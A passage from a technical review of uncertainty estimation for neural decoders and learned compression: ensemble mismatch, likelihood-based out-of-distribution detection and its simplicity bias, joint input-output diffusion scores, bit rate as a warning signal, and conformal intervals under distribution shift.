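The ensemble fell from near the top to little better than guessing on two of the three shifts. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between its parts. They trained every recurrent network on one autoencoder's latents, then paired those networks with different autoencoders.

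For example, suppose one autoencoder stores a velocity of 2 as the latent 2, and another stores it as −2. Both reconstruct it perfectly. A predictor trained with the first autoencoder has learned to add 1 to the latent at each step, because the velocity rises by 1. It correctly forecasts 3 when used with that autoencoder, but with the other it turns −2 into −1, which decodes to a velocity of 1. The two forecasts differ by 2 even on familiar data, and this disagreement can hide any further disagreement caused by a shift in the data.

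In a check on random noise, varying only the autoencoders created much more disagreement than varying only the recurrent networks. This fits the explanation, but the decisive test would be to train each recurrent network with its own autoencoder, which Ebert and colleagues recommend but have not reported doing. Their result therefore shows what happens to a mismatched ensemble, and is little evidence of how a properly trained one would detect shifts.

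Evidential regression's score also rises sharply on the distant flow regions, from 0.615 to 0.988. The paper suggests that combining the uncertainties captures how the two networks depend on each other. Alternatively, the recurrent network might be good at recognising unfamiliar motion by itself. The paper reports no detection scores for that network's uncertainty alone, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

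### How far the ranking can be trusted

The Gaussian process had an advantage it would lack in use. Ebert and colleagues searched for the kernel and length scale that best separated the shifted datasets from the familiar data and from one another, then reported how well the Gaussian process separated those same datasets. Its near-perfect scores show that the latents contained enough information to detect these shifts given the right settings, but not that anyone could have found those settings without examples of the shifts.

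They also adjusted the evidential network, which slightly increased its separation. The paper describes no similar tuning for the ensemble, so the ensemble's 0.952 on distant flow regions is arguably better evidence than the Gaussian process's 0.998.

The small number of runs is another reason for caution. Five familiar runs and five shifted ones form only 25 pairs, so an ROC-AUC computed over whole runs would be a multiple of 0.04, or of 0.02 with ties. A score such as 0.952 must therefore come from smaller units, probably single time steps. Neighbouring steps in a flow are very similar, so thousands of them provide far less evidence than thousands of independent simulations. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores.

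The ranking has differed in other applications. *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024) found that ensembles predicted images more accurately than dropout, but that the two estimated uncertainty about equally well. The flow experiment used a dropout rate of 0.001 and limited its Laplace approximation to 30 parameters, so it mostly compared particular implementations. Its results are good reason to distrust those implementations, but not to reject the methods altogether.

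### Detecting a shift and predicting an error

An uncertainty estimate can have a high ROC-AUC for detecting a shift and still predict reconstruction error poorly. Suppose a test set has 100 familiar inputs, 10 of which are reconstructed badly, and 100 shifted inputs, 30 of which are reconstructed badly. A perfect shift detector flags all the shifted inputs and no others, so 70 of its 100 alarms are for good reconstructions, and it misses 10 bad ones. Its ROC-AUC is 1 for detecting the shift but only 0.66 for detecting bad reconstructions.

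Ebert and colleagues report the autoencoder's error only on the reference data. They put their correlations between uncertainty and error in an online code repository rather than in the paper, so the paper's ROC-AUCs are evidence only about detection.

If the aim were to predict error, the Couette results could favour the Laplace approximation. A flow with a straight velocity profile may be easy to reconstruct, as a grey square was for an autoencoder trained on photographs. In that case, the Laplace approximation's low score was correct and the Gaussian process's high one was a false alarm. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian process may flag flows that the network handles well. After tuning, their Gaussian process even gave Couette flow a higher uncertainty than random noise.

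NVIDIA recommends separate tests for separate purposes. To see whether uncertainty keeps pace with error under a shift, it compares their growth:

G = (σ_new/σ_old) / (RMSE_new/RMSE_old),

where σ is the predicted standard deviation and RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A value of 1 means they grew by the same factor, and a lower value means the model has become overconfident. In the detonation test, UQ-SHRED had a G of about 0.8. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant to correct them on familiar data does not change G. For a Gaussian process whose variance has reached its ceiling, G halves each time the error doubles.

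Another measure, the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), shows how well the uncertainties rank the errors. One curve plots the average error of the remaining values as the most uncertain ones are discarded first. A second curve plots the same average when the values with the largest true errors are discarded first. AUSE is the area between the two curves, so 0 means the uncertainties rank the errors perfectly.

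In *Error Aware Distribution Prediction for Lightweight Implicit Neural Representations*, Li, Balla and Levine (2026) used it to test a different form of neural compression. They trained a small network to return the value at any position in a single 3D dataset, then stored the network instead of the data. The networks were 384 times smaller than the data for two simulation datasets and 12 times smaller for two CT scans. Because each network stores only its own training data, the experiment measures how well uncertainty predicts error when there is no distribution shift.

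Evidential regression ranked the errors best on one simulation, but not on the other three datasets. On a scan of blood vessels, its uncertainty map missed fine vessels where the error was high. Its reconstructions were also worse, with a PSNR 1.6 to 4.4 dB lower than that of a network trained only on squared error. A 4.4 dB drop means nearly three times the squared error.

The best ordering on those other three datasets came from a network that divided the range of values into 256 bins and predicted a probability for each. The uncertainty estimate was the spread of the probabilities across the bins. This method can represent two quite different plausible values for a point near a sharp edge. But the spread comes from a single network's output, so it may fail on unfamiliar data for the same reason as evidential regression.

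Saklani, Pugmire and colleagues (2026), in *REV-INR*, trained an evidential network to predict its own errors more directly. They added the penalty

1 − ρ(epistemic uncertainty, error)

to the loss, where ρ is the correlation across the dataset. On a CT scan of a foot and a hurricane simulation, the resulting uncertainty matched the error better than that of a dropout network or a network with five decoders. This makes sense for a stored dataset, because the true errors are available during training. In effect, the network stores a rough map of its errors along with the data. A compressor for new inputs would have to generalise that map to data it has never seen, which this experiment did not test.

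Durasov and colleagues' method predicts errors well on familiar data with less computation. It feeds a network's prediction back in as an extra input and measures how much the next prediction differs. On validation images of digits and small photographs, that difference had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual prediction error. But the comparison used classifiers on familiar kinds of images, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict a decoder's errors on unfamiliar data.

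### The missing test on image codecs

No one appears to have published a test of these five methods as warnings of bad output from a learned image codec. *Exploring Resolution Fields for Scalable Image Compression with Uncertainty Guidance* (2023) noted that there was little work on uncertainty in image compression, and its own method models only noise. More recent codecs use uncertainty mainly to save bits or improve quality. *High Frequency Matters* (2024) uses it to decide how to encode the errors left by a diffusion model, and *CADC* (2026) uses it to vary the precision of the latents across an image.

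The closest experiment is the video codec of Ma and colleagues. Its decoder splits into four branches that produce different estimates of the motion between frames and of the remaining correction. Another network combines these estimates into the final picture. Using four branches instead of one reduced the bit rate by 6.4% to 8.7% at equal quality on four sets of test videos.

Because the ensemble's branches shared most of the decoder, even eight of them added only 48% to the computation and 10% to the number of parameters, whereas six separate networks would have added about 500% to both. But an error in the shared layers affects every branch, so disagreement between the branches cannot reveal it.

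The disagreement maps highlight fast movement and object edges, where motion is hard to estimate. Ma and colleagues expect the branches to disagree strongly on out-of-distribution video, but they did not test this or compare the disagreement with the actual error. Their training method makes such a warning harder to interpret, because an early stage corrects only the most accurate branch at each pixel, which encourages the branches to differ even on familiar video.

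In codecs with diffusion decoders, the spread between repeated runs does not reveal any mistake that every run makes. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) cautions that such a spread can mislead if the decoder generates realistic images from outside the true distribution.

A direct test would be fairly easy, because researchers can measure a codec's true error on any test image. They could train several decoders for one encoder, apply the other four methods, and compress photographs, screenshots and pathology slides. They would need to choose every setting using only the photographs, then compare each method's uncertainty estimates with the measured error on the other images.

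## Scoring how unusual an input is

Ensembles and dropout need extra networks or extra passes. A codec with variable-length files already produces a score of how unusual its input is, at no extra cost. A picture's cost in bits is the sum of its latents' negative log probabilities, as *Learned Compression for Images and Point Clouds* (2024) sets out. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the length of the file is the negative log probability that the entropy model assigns to the whole set of latents. With a hyperprior, the total includes the summary *z*:

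bits = −log₂ Q(z) − log₂ Q(y|z).

The receiver can measure the file's length as soon as the file arrives. It can also compute how many bits each latent took, and so map which parts of the picture took the most. Pictures take more bits when the entropy model assigns them a low probability, so a long file ought to be a warning that the input is unusual.

### The cheapest picture of all

Suppose a picture has 100 independent latent values, and the entropy model correctly models each one as a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3. A familiar picture takes about 363 bits, with a standard deviation of about 10 bits. A picture whose latents are all zero (a blank one, if the encoder maps flat areas to zeros) takes only 292. It is the most probable single picture, but its bit count is seven standard deviations below average, so the training data would almost never include anything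 like it.

This is because pictures that take an ordinary number of bits are each less probable than the blank one, but there are so many of them that together they have nearly all the probability. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this as an inherent limitation of likelihood, the probability or density that a model assigns to an input. Better training would not help, because the entropy model in the example was already perfect. With a hyperprior, blank areas take even fewer bits. Once the summary gives a standard deviation of 0.2, each zero takes only 0.018 bits.

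An obvious remedy is to flag unusually short files as well as long ones. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) gives the usual form of this typicality test, which accepts an input only if −log *p*(x) is close to its average on familiar data. The test would catch the blank picture, but it would miss a picture with zeros in half its latents and fours in the other half, because that picture takes 355 bits, well within the normal range.

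The bit count also contains no information about the decoder. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that a variational autoencoder's rate depends only on the encoder, while its distortion depends on both the encoder and the decoder. A faulty decoder could therefore ruin every picture without changing any file's length.

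### House numbers that cost less than photographs

The idea of using a density model to reject unfamiliar inputs dates to at least 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it on modern networks. They trained Glow, an invertible network that can calculate exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10's small photographs. New CIFAR-10 photographs required an average of 3.46 bits per colour value, compared with only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise required fewer bits for handwritten digits (1.83) than for new pictures of clothing (2.96).

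Splitting code length into entropy and waste, as before, helps explain this. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, it needed 2.06 bits per value to encode them. The model trained on photographs was worse suited to house numbers and wasted roughly 0.33 bits per value on them. But house numbers have so little entropy that their total code length was still more than one bit per value below that of the photographs.

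The same reversal appeared in two other kinds of generative model. It also appeared throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to photographs than to house numbers.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, showed that likelihood depends heavily on how simple an image is. Of the 12 datasets they gave to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, plain single-colour images had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. When they averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, its likelihood rose steadily. Across datasets, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the images' size after lossless compression,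 so PNG file size would have performed almost the same as likelihood in detecting unfamiliar images.

They therefore subtracted the lossless compressor's bits, L(x), from the model's:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

The compressor stands in for a model with no particular training set, so S roughly estimates the waste. An image no longer scores well just because it is simple.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
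|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

*ROC-AUC for models trained on CIFAR-10, from Serrà and colleagues.*

The correction works very well for simple images but much less well for other photographs. Even the score of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates its performance, because Serrà and colleagues compared each dataset with the model's training images. By that test, new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618, even though they were the kind of image the model had trained on.

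The sender could calculate L(x) from the original, but the receiver could only compress the reconstruction, which has already lost detail. A lossy codec's bit count also excludes the information the encoder discarded, so subtracting a lossless count from it no longer isolates the wasted bits.

### Later explanations and corrections

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that models almost never generate the simple images to which they assign such high likelihood because these images vary in few independent ways. The region around them therefore has a tiny volume and contains little probability despite its high density. Checking an estimate of the number of independent ways, or dimension, along with the likelihood worked clearly better than checking likelihood alone.

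Another approach, density-of-states estimation, measures how common an input's likelihood and other model statistics are among familiar data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes a three-statistic version in its benchmark for brain recordings. Other researchers penalise likelihoods that vary across an ensemble of models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that all these corrections still reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers for the whole input.

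With any score, whether high or low values signal an anomaly can depend on the outliers. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studied the common experiment in which a model trains on all but one class of a dataset and must detect the class left out. When that class overlaps the others in the space where the detector compares images, detection can fall to chance or the scores can reverse. The correct reading of a score then depends on which class is missing, which a user would not know. Image data may be especially prone to this problem, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the likelihood failure is rare in tabular data.

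### Scoring the input and output together

All these scores concern the input, but a user wants to know about the output. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) score the input and output as a pair. They train a network Ψ to turn an input *x*, such as the current state of a fluid, into an output *y*, such as its later state. Separately, they train a diffusion model on the true pairs (x, y). For a new input, they compute Ψ(x) and use the diffusion model to estimate log p(x, Ψ(x)). They flag the prediction if this estimate is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a sample of training data, usually 32 examples. The method doesn't require the true output for the new input.

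The diffusion model learns *s*, the slope of the log density, at every level of added noise. This is the same slope that determines a denoising autoencoder's reconstruction error. Writing *z* for the pair, the method follows *z* along a path from data (time 0) to pure noise (time T) and calculates

log p₀(z₀) = log p_T(z_T) − ∫₀ᵀ ½σₜ² (∇·s)(zₜ, t) dt.

The first term is the log density of the noise at the end of the path, where the noise follows a known bell curve. The integral corrects for how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around the pair. The result estimates the density itself, so a point between two clusters should get a low score even where the slope is zero.

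### Why the pair can reveal more

The joint score has two parts:

log p(x, Ψ(x)) = log p(x) + log p(Ψ(x) | x).

The second part can be low because the output is implausible for that input, or because outputs for such inputs are hard to predict. Raonić and colleagues illustrate the second case with a function that is a slow wave for negative *x* and oscillates 50 times as fast for positive *x*. Both halves are equally common in training, so p(x) does not distinguish them. A small network fits the slow half well, but on the fast half it returns something close to the average. The diffusion model cannot follow the fast half either, and it spreads its probability there over the whole range from −1 to 1. If it confined its probability on the slow half to a band 0.1 wide, the density there would be 20 times as high, and the joint score would be lower on the fast half, where the predictions fail.

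A larger test used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The researchers trained the networks on three families of starting conditions and tested them on six. One family, made of superimposed sine waves, had the highest input likelihoods but large prediction errors. A decision counted as correct if the method flagged a prediction with a large error or accepted one with a small error. Decisions based on input likelihood were correct 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the joint score. Four other scores based on the input alone reached at most 49%.

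The sine-wave family was one of the three in the training data, so its flows were familiar, but they were hard to predict and the network would have needed many more examples. Here the joint score identified a difficult task rather than a distribution shift, which is arguably more useful to someone who cares about the error.

But Raonić and colleagues set the thresholds using only the other two training families, because they knew the errors on the sine waves were large. The paper prints one example per family, with log-likelihoods of about 5.48 and 5.47 for those two families and 4.99 for the sine waves. If all three families had contributed equally and there were no variation within each, the threshold would have been about 5.13. The method would then have accepted the example from a milder sine-wave family, which scored 5.26 and had an error at least twice that of any example it rightly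 accepted. To reproduce this result, a user would first need to know which parts of the training data the network handles badly.

### Results on five tasks

In the other fluid experiment, the networks trained on a single family of flows. For the wave equation, they trained on 1,000 examples and were tested on both rougher and smoother starting waves. For humidity, they trained on South American weather from 2016 to 2021 and made 12-hour forecasts for 2023 there and in three other regions. The last task was to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. The networks trained on one type of tumour and were also tested on a milder type, a different kind of scan and side views.

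| Task | Accuracy, joint likelihood | Accuracy, best alternative | ROC-AUC, joint likelihood | ROC-AUC, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| Fluid flow, one family | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fluid flow, three families | 0.947 | 0.788 | 0.992 | 0.918 |
| Humidity | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Brain tumours | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.808 |

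*Detection of predictions with large errors, from Raonić and colleagues. The best alternative is the highest of four other scores from the same diffusion model, chosen separately for each column.*

These ROC-AUCs measure how well the score detects large errors, not how well it detects a shift. An error counts as large if it is above the 95th percentile of errors on the sample of training data. On the wave equation, the method accepted a prediction with a large error in 4% of all cases and flagged one with a small error in 10.5%.

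The four alternatives measure properties such as the curvature of the path from data to noise. The researchers adapted them to score input-output pairs too, and likelihood clearly beat them on only one task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including the output rather than from the choice of statistic. A classifier trained on 112 test examples with known errors did much worse, averaging 0.617 accuracy.

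Only the wave experiment included uncertainty methods like those compared earlier. Monte Carlo dropout reached a ROC-AUC of at most 0.642, and Rate-In, which tunes the dropout rates for each input, reached 0.816. The joint score reached 0.955 for a version of the network trained with dropout. The comparison omits ensembles and Gaussian processes, which had done best on the flow autoencoder.

Raonić and colleagues report a very strong correlation between the joint score and the actual error, but show it in scatter plots without a coefficient. To turn scores into error estimates, they fitted a curve of the form *a* e^(−bx) + *c*, where *x* is the score, to about 64 test examples with known answers. For one wave, the estimate was 0.21 ± 0.02 and the true error was 0.227. For the printed sine-wave flow, the estimate was 0.578 ± 0.022 and the true error was 0.451. The second estimate correctly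 indicated a bad prediction, but it missed the true error by much more than its stated margin.

Scoring one prediction took 0.21 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, or 0.02 seconds with a rougher estimate of the integral that was just as accurate in the wave test. This was faster than Rate-In but slower than plain dropout with the same number of random samples. Training a second network is the larger burden. For the wave equation, this network had 22.2 million parameters, slightly more than the network whose predictions it scored, and its scores were poor indicators of the error until it had trained for some time.

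### What the scorer takes for granted

The theoretical argument for the method is that if the average error on training-like data is at most ε, then for most such data

log(error) ≤ α log ε − log p(x, Ψ(x)) + a small term,

for some α between 0 and 1. "Most" refers to the training distribution, so the argument does not cover the unfamiliar inputs that the method is meant to catch. The proof also replaces the true output with the predicted one, which is valid only if the error is already small. It assumes that densities never exceed 1, although the log-likelihoods printed in the paper are positive. And it needs a smooth density, whereas the pairs produced by a deterministic equation lie on an infinitely thin surface. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic and say that it needs checking by experiment, so the evidence for the method is its test results.

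Even if the inequality held, it would only set an upper limit on the error. When the score is low, the error could be large but need not be, so false alarms are to be expected.

The diffusion model must be trained on true outputs for many inputs, and it treats whatever is in that data as normal. If the training simulations share a mistake, a prediction that repeats it will score well. The scores also depend on which network made the predictions. One architecture had both higher likelihoods and larger errors than two others, so the score cannot be used to choose between networks.

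Simple data also gets higher scores here. In a test on image classifiers, the diffusion model received each photograph along with a uniform layer encoding the predicted label. House numbers again scored higher than CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding noise to the layer when the classifier was unsure removed the reversal, but the two sets of scores still overlapped. With brain scans, the highest scores often went to predictions that missed a tumour entirely, because an empty outline is simple. Replacing the background with faint noise during training largely fixed this, but it required knowing which pixels were background.

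The method suits a predictor network that forecasts physical fields. For long forecasts made in several steps, however, scoring only the final forecast failed to flag some with relative errors above 20%. The researchers therefore average that score with the score of a forecast made in one step.

A receiver could also apply the method to a codec, with the latent as the input and the reconstruction as the output. It would miss some miscompressions, because if a file fits a 6 and an 8 equally well, a correct scorer gives both reconstructions the same likelihood. A blurred reconstruction might also score higher than the original, just as the blank picture was more probable than any familiar one.

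### Bit rate as a warning of bad reconstructions

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether a learned image codec's bit count predicts bad reconstructions. In the closest experiment, *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) trained a classifier to compress pictures of clothing into three numbers and name the garment from them. The classifier's rate, much like a codec's bit count, measures how far the code for one picture departs from the codes of the training data as a whole. The paper compared this rate with the entropy of the classifier's answer, which is high when the classifier is undecided.

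| What the score had to detect | Rate | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.976 | 0.908 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.927 | 0.832 |
| Clothing upside down | 0.897 | 0.864 |
| Clothing mirrored left to right | 0.687 | 0.657 |
| The classifier's own mistakes | 0.847 | 0.912 |

*ROC-AUC, from Alemi and colleagues.*

The rate was better for detecting unfamiliar pictures and worse for detecting wrong answers. One handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, although the classifier labelled it correctly and confidently. The rate also distinguished clothing from digits, which Glow's likelihood had failed to do. This is probably because the three numbers keep what distinguishes garments, so the simplicity of a digit's pixels matters less. An image codec has to keep the pixels, so it may behave more like Glow.

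Researchers using compressors to detect anomalies have mostly measured distortion instead. Ley and Silva (2022), in *Lossy Compression for Robust Unsupervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, built an autoencoder with a codec's entropy model for sensor readings from a pumping system. They trained it to minimise rate and distortion together, but flagged anomalies only by reconstruction error. Ashraf, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Outliers in AI-based Image Compression*, looked for failed compressions of microscope and X-ray images using PSNR and three measures of structural similarity. Both methods need the original data, so a receiver cannot use them.

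Lu and colleagues note that a perturbed input can change a codec's latents, probabilities and bit rate as well as its quality, so the bit count probably carries some information about how unusual the input is. Heavy noise, for example, made learned codecs' files larger. Fog could instead make a file smaller, wrongly suggesting that the input is familiar when the codec has erased the faint detail that a classifier needs.

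Complexity could also make the bit count look like a better predictor of error than it is. At a fixed λ, a photograph full of fine texture tends to take more bits and have a larger error than a picture of the sky. Bit count and error would therefore be correlated even on familiar data, so a test would have to compare pictures of similar complexity to find out whether the bit count adds any information about error.

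## Conformal error bars and what distribution shift does to them

A likelihood or a bit count can rank inputs, but neither gives the size of the error in units such as decibels or degrees. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on calibration data to build an interval that contains the truth at a chosen rate. This coverage is mathematically guaranteed for any network and any error distribution, provided that new data resemble the calibration data, a condition that distribution shift breaks.

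### Ninety-nine past errors

Suppose a receiver wants a 90% interval for a temperature that a decoder has reconstructed. Someone with access to the originals compresses and decompresses 99 weather fields that the networks never trained on, and records the absolute error in each. They take the 90th smallest error, say 0.8 K, as the half-width of the interval. When the decoder returns 15.0 °C for a new field, the receiver reports 14.2 to 15.8 °C.

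With *n* calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the half-width is the *k*-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out. With only eight errors, *k* would be 9, and since there is no ninth error the interval has to be infinitely wide.

The rule works because, if the new error and the 99 old ones come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. It falls within the interval if its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. The argument needs only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 100 errors would not change their joint distribution. If the network is poor, the intervals are wide but still valid.

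The 90% coverage is an average over both possible calibration sets and inputs. For any particular set of 99 calibration errors, the true coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Because coverage is also averaged over inputs, the guarantee still holds if the intervals always cover the easiest 90% of pictures and never cover the rest. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024) point out in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* that a guarantee for each individual input is generally impossible.

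The simplest interval also has the same width for every input, so it cannot show which reconstructions are bad. To vary the width, users divide each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate *u*(*x*), such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and take the 90th smallest ratio, *q*. The new interval is the prediction plus or minus *q* × *u*(*x*).

### Doubling the error

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. With plenty of calibration data, the half-width of a 90% interval is 1.645σ. If a shift doubles the standard deviation but the half-width stays the same, the coverage becomes

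P(|error| ≤ 1.645σ) = 2Φ(1.645/2) − 1 ≈ 0.59,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The receiver still reports a 90% interval of the same width, although it now misses the truth 41% of the time. If the shift triples the standard deviation, coverage falls to 42%. More calibration data from the old source would not help, because the half-width would only settle more precisely on the wrong value.

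Intervals of varying width do better if the uncertainty estimate grows with the error. For normally distributed errors, coverage under the shift is 2Φ(1.645G) − 1, where G is NVIDIA's ratio of the estimate's growth to the error's growth. Coverage stays at 90% if G = 1 and falls to 81% if G = 0.8, which is roughly UQ-SHRED's G in the detonation test. Conformal calibration leaves G unchanged, which is why it could improve UQ-SHRED's intervals on the closer simulation but not on the further one.

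### Reweighting the calibration errors

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) proposed a correction for one kind of shift. In a covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. The correction weights each calibration error by the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the calibration data).

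The new input also receives a weight, and its error is treated as infinitely large as a precaution. The half-width is the smallest value for which errors no larger than it carry at least 90% of the total weight.

Suppose that 90% of the calibration pictures are photographs, with an error standard deviation of 1, and 10% are screenshots, with a standard deviation of 2. The ordinary 90% interval has a half-width of about 1.8. If half of the new pictures are screenshots, it covers only 78% of the new pictures. Weighting the calibration photographs by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and the screenshots by 0.5/0.1 = 5 raises the half-width to 2.6 and restores 90% coverage. That 90% is still an average of 99% for photographs and 81% for screenshots.

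Uneven weights reduce the effective size of the calibration set. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of calibration errors at (Σw)²/Σw², which is 360 for the 1,000 pictures in this example. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this makes coverage more variable. Guarantees that scale with the largest weight weaken more. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group of inputs has a density ratio of about 21, so such a guarantee is only as strong as it would be with a calibration set about 21 times smaller.

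The theorem also assumes that the user knows the density ratio. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls this the key assumption. In practice users estimate the ratio, for instance by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, and any error in the estimate weakens the guarantee. Estimating the ratio is manageable with a few variables but much harder with whole images.

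The two sets of data must also overlap. Formally, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states, the new data may not include any kind of input that has zero probability in the calibration data. If the calibration set could never have contained a screenshot, there are no screenshot errors to give more weight to. Inputs that are possible but much rarer in the calibration data than in the new data can get infinitely wide intervals. With 99 calibration errors whose weights add up to 99, this happens to any new input with a weight above 11. The infinite width is a fair warning, but it comes entirely from the density ratio, which is one more score of how unusual the input is.

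A receiver has a further problem because its input is the compressed file. When the pictures change from photographs to comics, the same file may stand for a different original, which breaks the covariate-shift assumption that the outcome for a given input stays the same. The encoder still produces the same file from a given original, so statisticians call this a label shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that weighting can handle label shift too, but the weights depend on how common each original is in the new data, and the receiver would have to work that out from compressed files alone. The covariate-shift assumption holds automatically for the sender, whose input is the original, but the sender can measure the error directly and doesn't need to predict it.

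### Intervals for every pixel

Most conformal work on images concerns MRI or restoration, which means removing noise or blur, or enlarging small pictures. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* puts an interval around every pixel of a shortened scan. One network reconstructs the image, and two more use the reconstruction to predict how far the true brightness of each pixel might lie below and above the reconstructed value. These two train on the pinball loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than the other. For the 95th percentile, it penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is a value that the truth exceeds 5% of the time.

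Calibration on 689 held-out brain volumes then multiplies all the predicted distances by a single factor λ.

| Acceleration | Interval width, T1 scans | Interval width, FLAIR scans | λ | Correlation of width with true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.1% | 3.4% | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| 4× | 3.4% | 5.3% | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| 6× | 4.0% | 6.1% | 1.59 | 0.92 |
| 8× | 4.8% | 7.3% | 1.74 | 0.91 |
| 10× | 5.4% | 8.3% | 1.87 | 0.90 |

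*Brain scans. Widths are averages, as a share of the maximum brightness. T1 and FLAIR are two common types of scan.*

The factor λ is above 1 throughout, so the networks' own intervals were too narrow even on familiar scans. The correlations are high, but the researchers blurred both maps before comparing them. Without blurring, the overall correlation dropped to 0.39, although the average within small patches was still 0.84. The paper does not report the share of pixels that fell inside the intervals. It also gives the miss rate α as 90%, which would mean 10% coverage by its own formulas, so the 90% is presumably the coverage.

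A simpler method, which predicts the size of the error directly, had a correlation of 0.69 on brains but only 0.24 on knees at fourfold acceleration. Calibration multiplies every width by the same number, which cannot change a correlation, so the paper's explanation, a small knee calibration set, cannot be right. The smaller knee training set is a likelier cause. Because the conformal step only rescales the widths, it also does not help find the bad regions. That ability comes entirely from the networks that predict the widths, and they can fail on unfamiliar data like any others.

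The evidence on unusual scans is encouraging but mostly visual. In the brain examples, the intervals widened around lesions and the marks of earlier surgery, where the reconstruction error was also high. In a knee with a torn meniscus, they stayed narrow, as an error estimate should, because the network had reconstructed the tear well.

The researchers also tested two shifts at sixfold acceleration. When they added an artificial bright lesion to the images, the intervals widened markedly around it. But the design multiplies each predicted distance by the brightness of the reconstruction, so a bright spot gets a wider interval even if the networks do not respond to it. A dark lesion would have been a harder test. When they changed which measurements the scanner skipped, both the error and the interval widths increased. They report no coverage for either shift, so we do not know whether the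 intervals widened enough.

The paper warns that the intervals will be unreliable if the reconstruction network is confidently wrong. The design makes this likely, because the networks that set the widths receive only the reconstruction, not the scanner's measurements. If an invented detail looks like normal anatomy, they are unlikely to widen the interval around it.

*QUTCC* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network that takes the desired percentile as an extra input. Calibration adjusts the percentiles requested from the network instead of scaling every interval by the same factor, so some pixels' intervals can widen more than others. With a 90% coverage target, the average interval was narrower than that of an earlier method using an equally deep network, falling from 0.063 to 0.059 for one kind of artificial noise and from 0.110 to 0.108 for MRI. The largest reduction, from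 0.047 to 0.040 on another kind of noise, is partly due to the earlier method's intervals being wider than the target required, since they covered 95% of pixels and QUTCC's covered 91%. In one MRI example, QUTCC's uncertainty map picked out an invented structure more precisely than the earlier method's map. The paper leaves distribution shift to future work.

Pixel coverage offers little protection against small errors that change an image's meaning. Miscompressions typically affect around 0.1% of an image, but intervals that cover 90% of the pixels can miss the other 10%, which could include every pixel of an altered digit.

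### A bound on the quality of the whole image

Someone receiving an image may care more about its overall quality than about single pixels. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, compute a bound on a quality score such as PSNR without the true image. A generative network produces 32 images that could plausibly have given the same measurements. The method scores the reconstruction against each of them as if it were the true image, and takes a pessimistic value, near the fifth percentile for PSNR. It then adds a correction learned from calibration images. If the fifth percentile is 31 dB and the correction is −0.5 dB, the bound is 30.5 dB.

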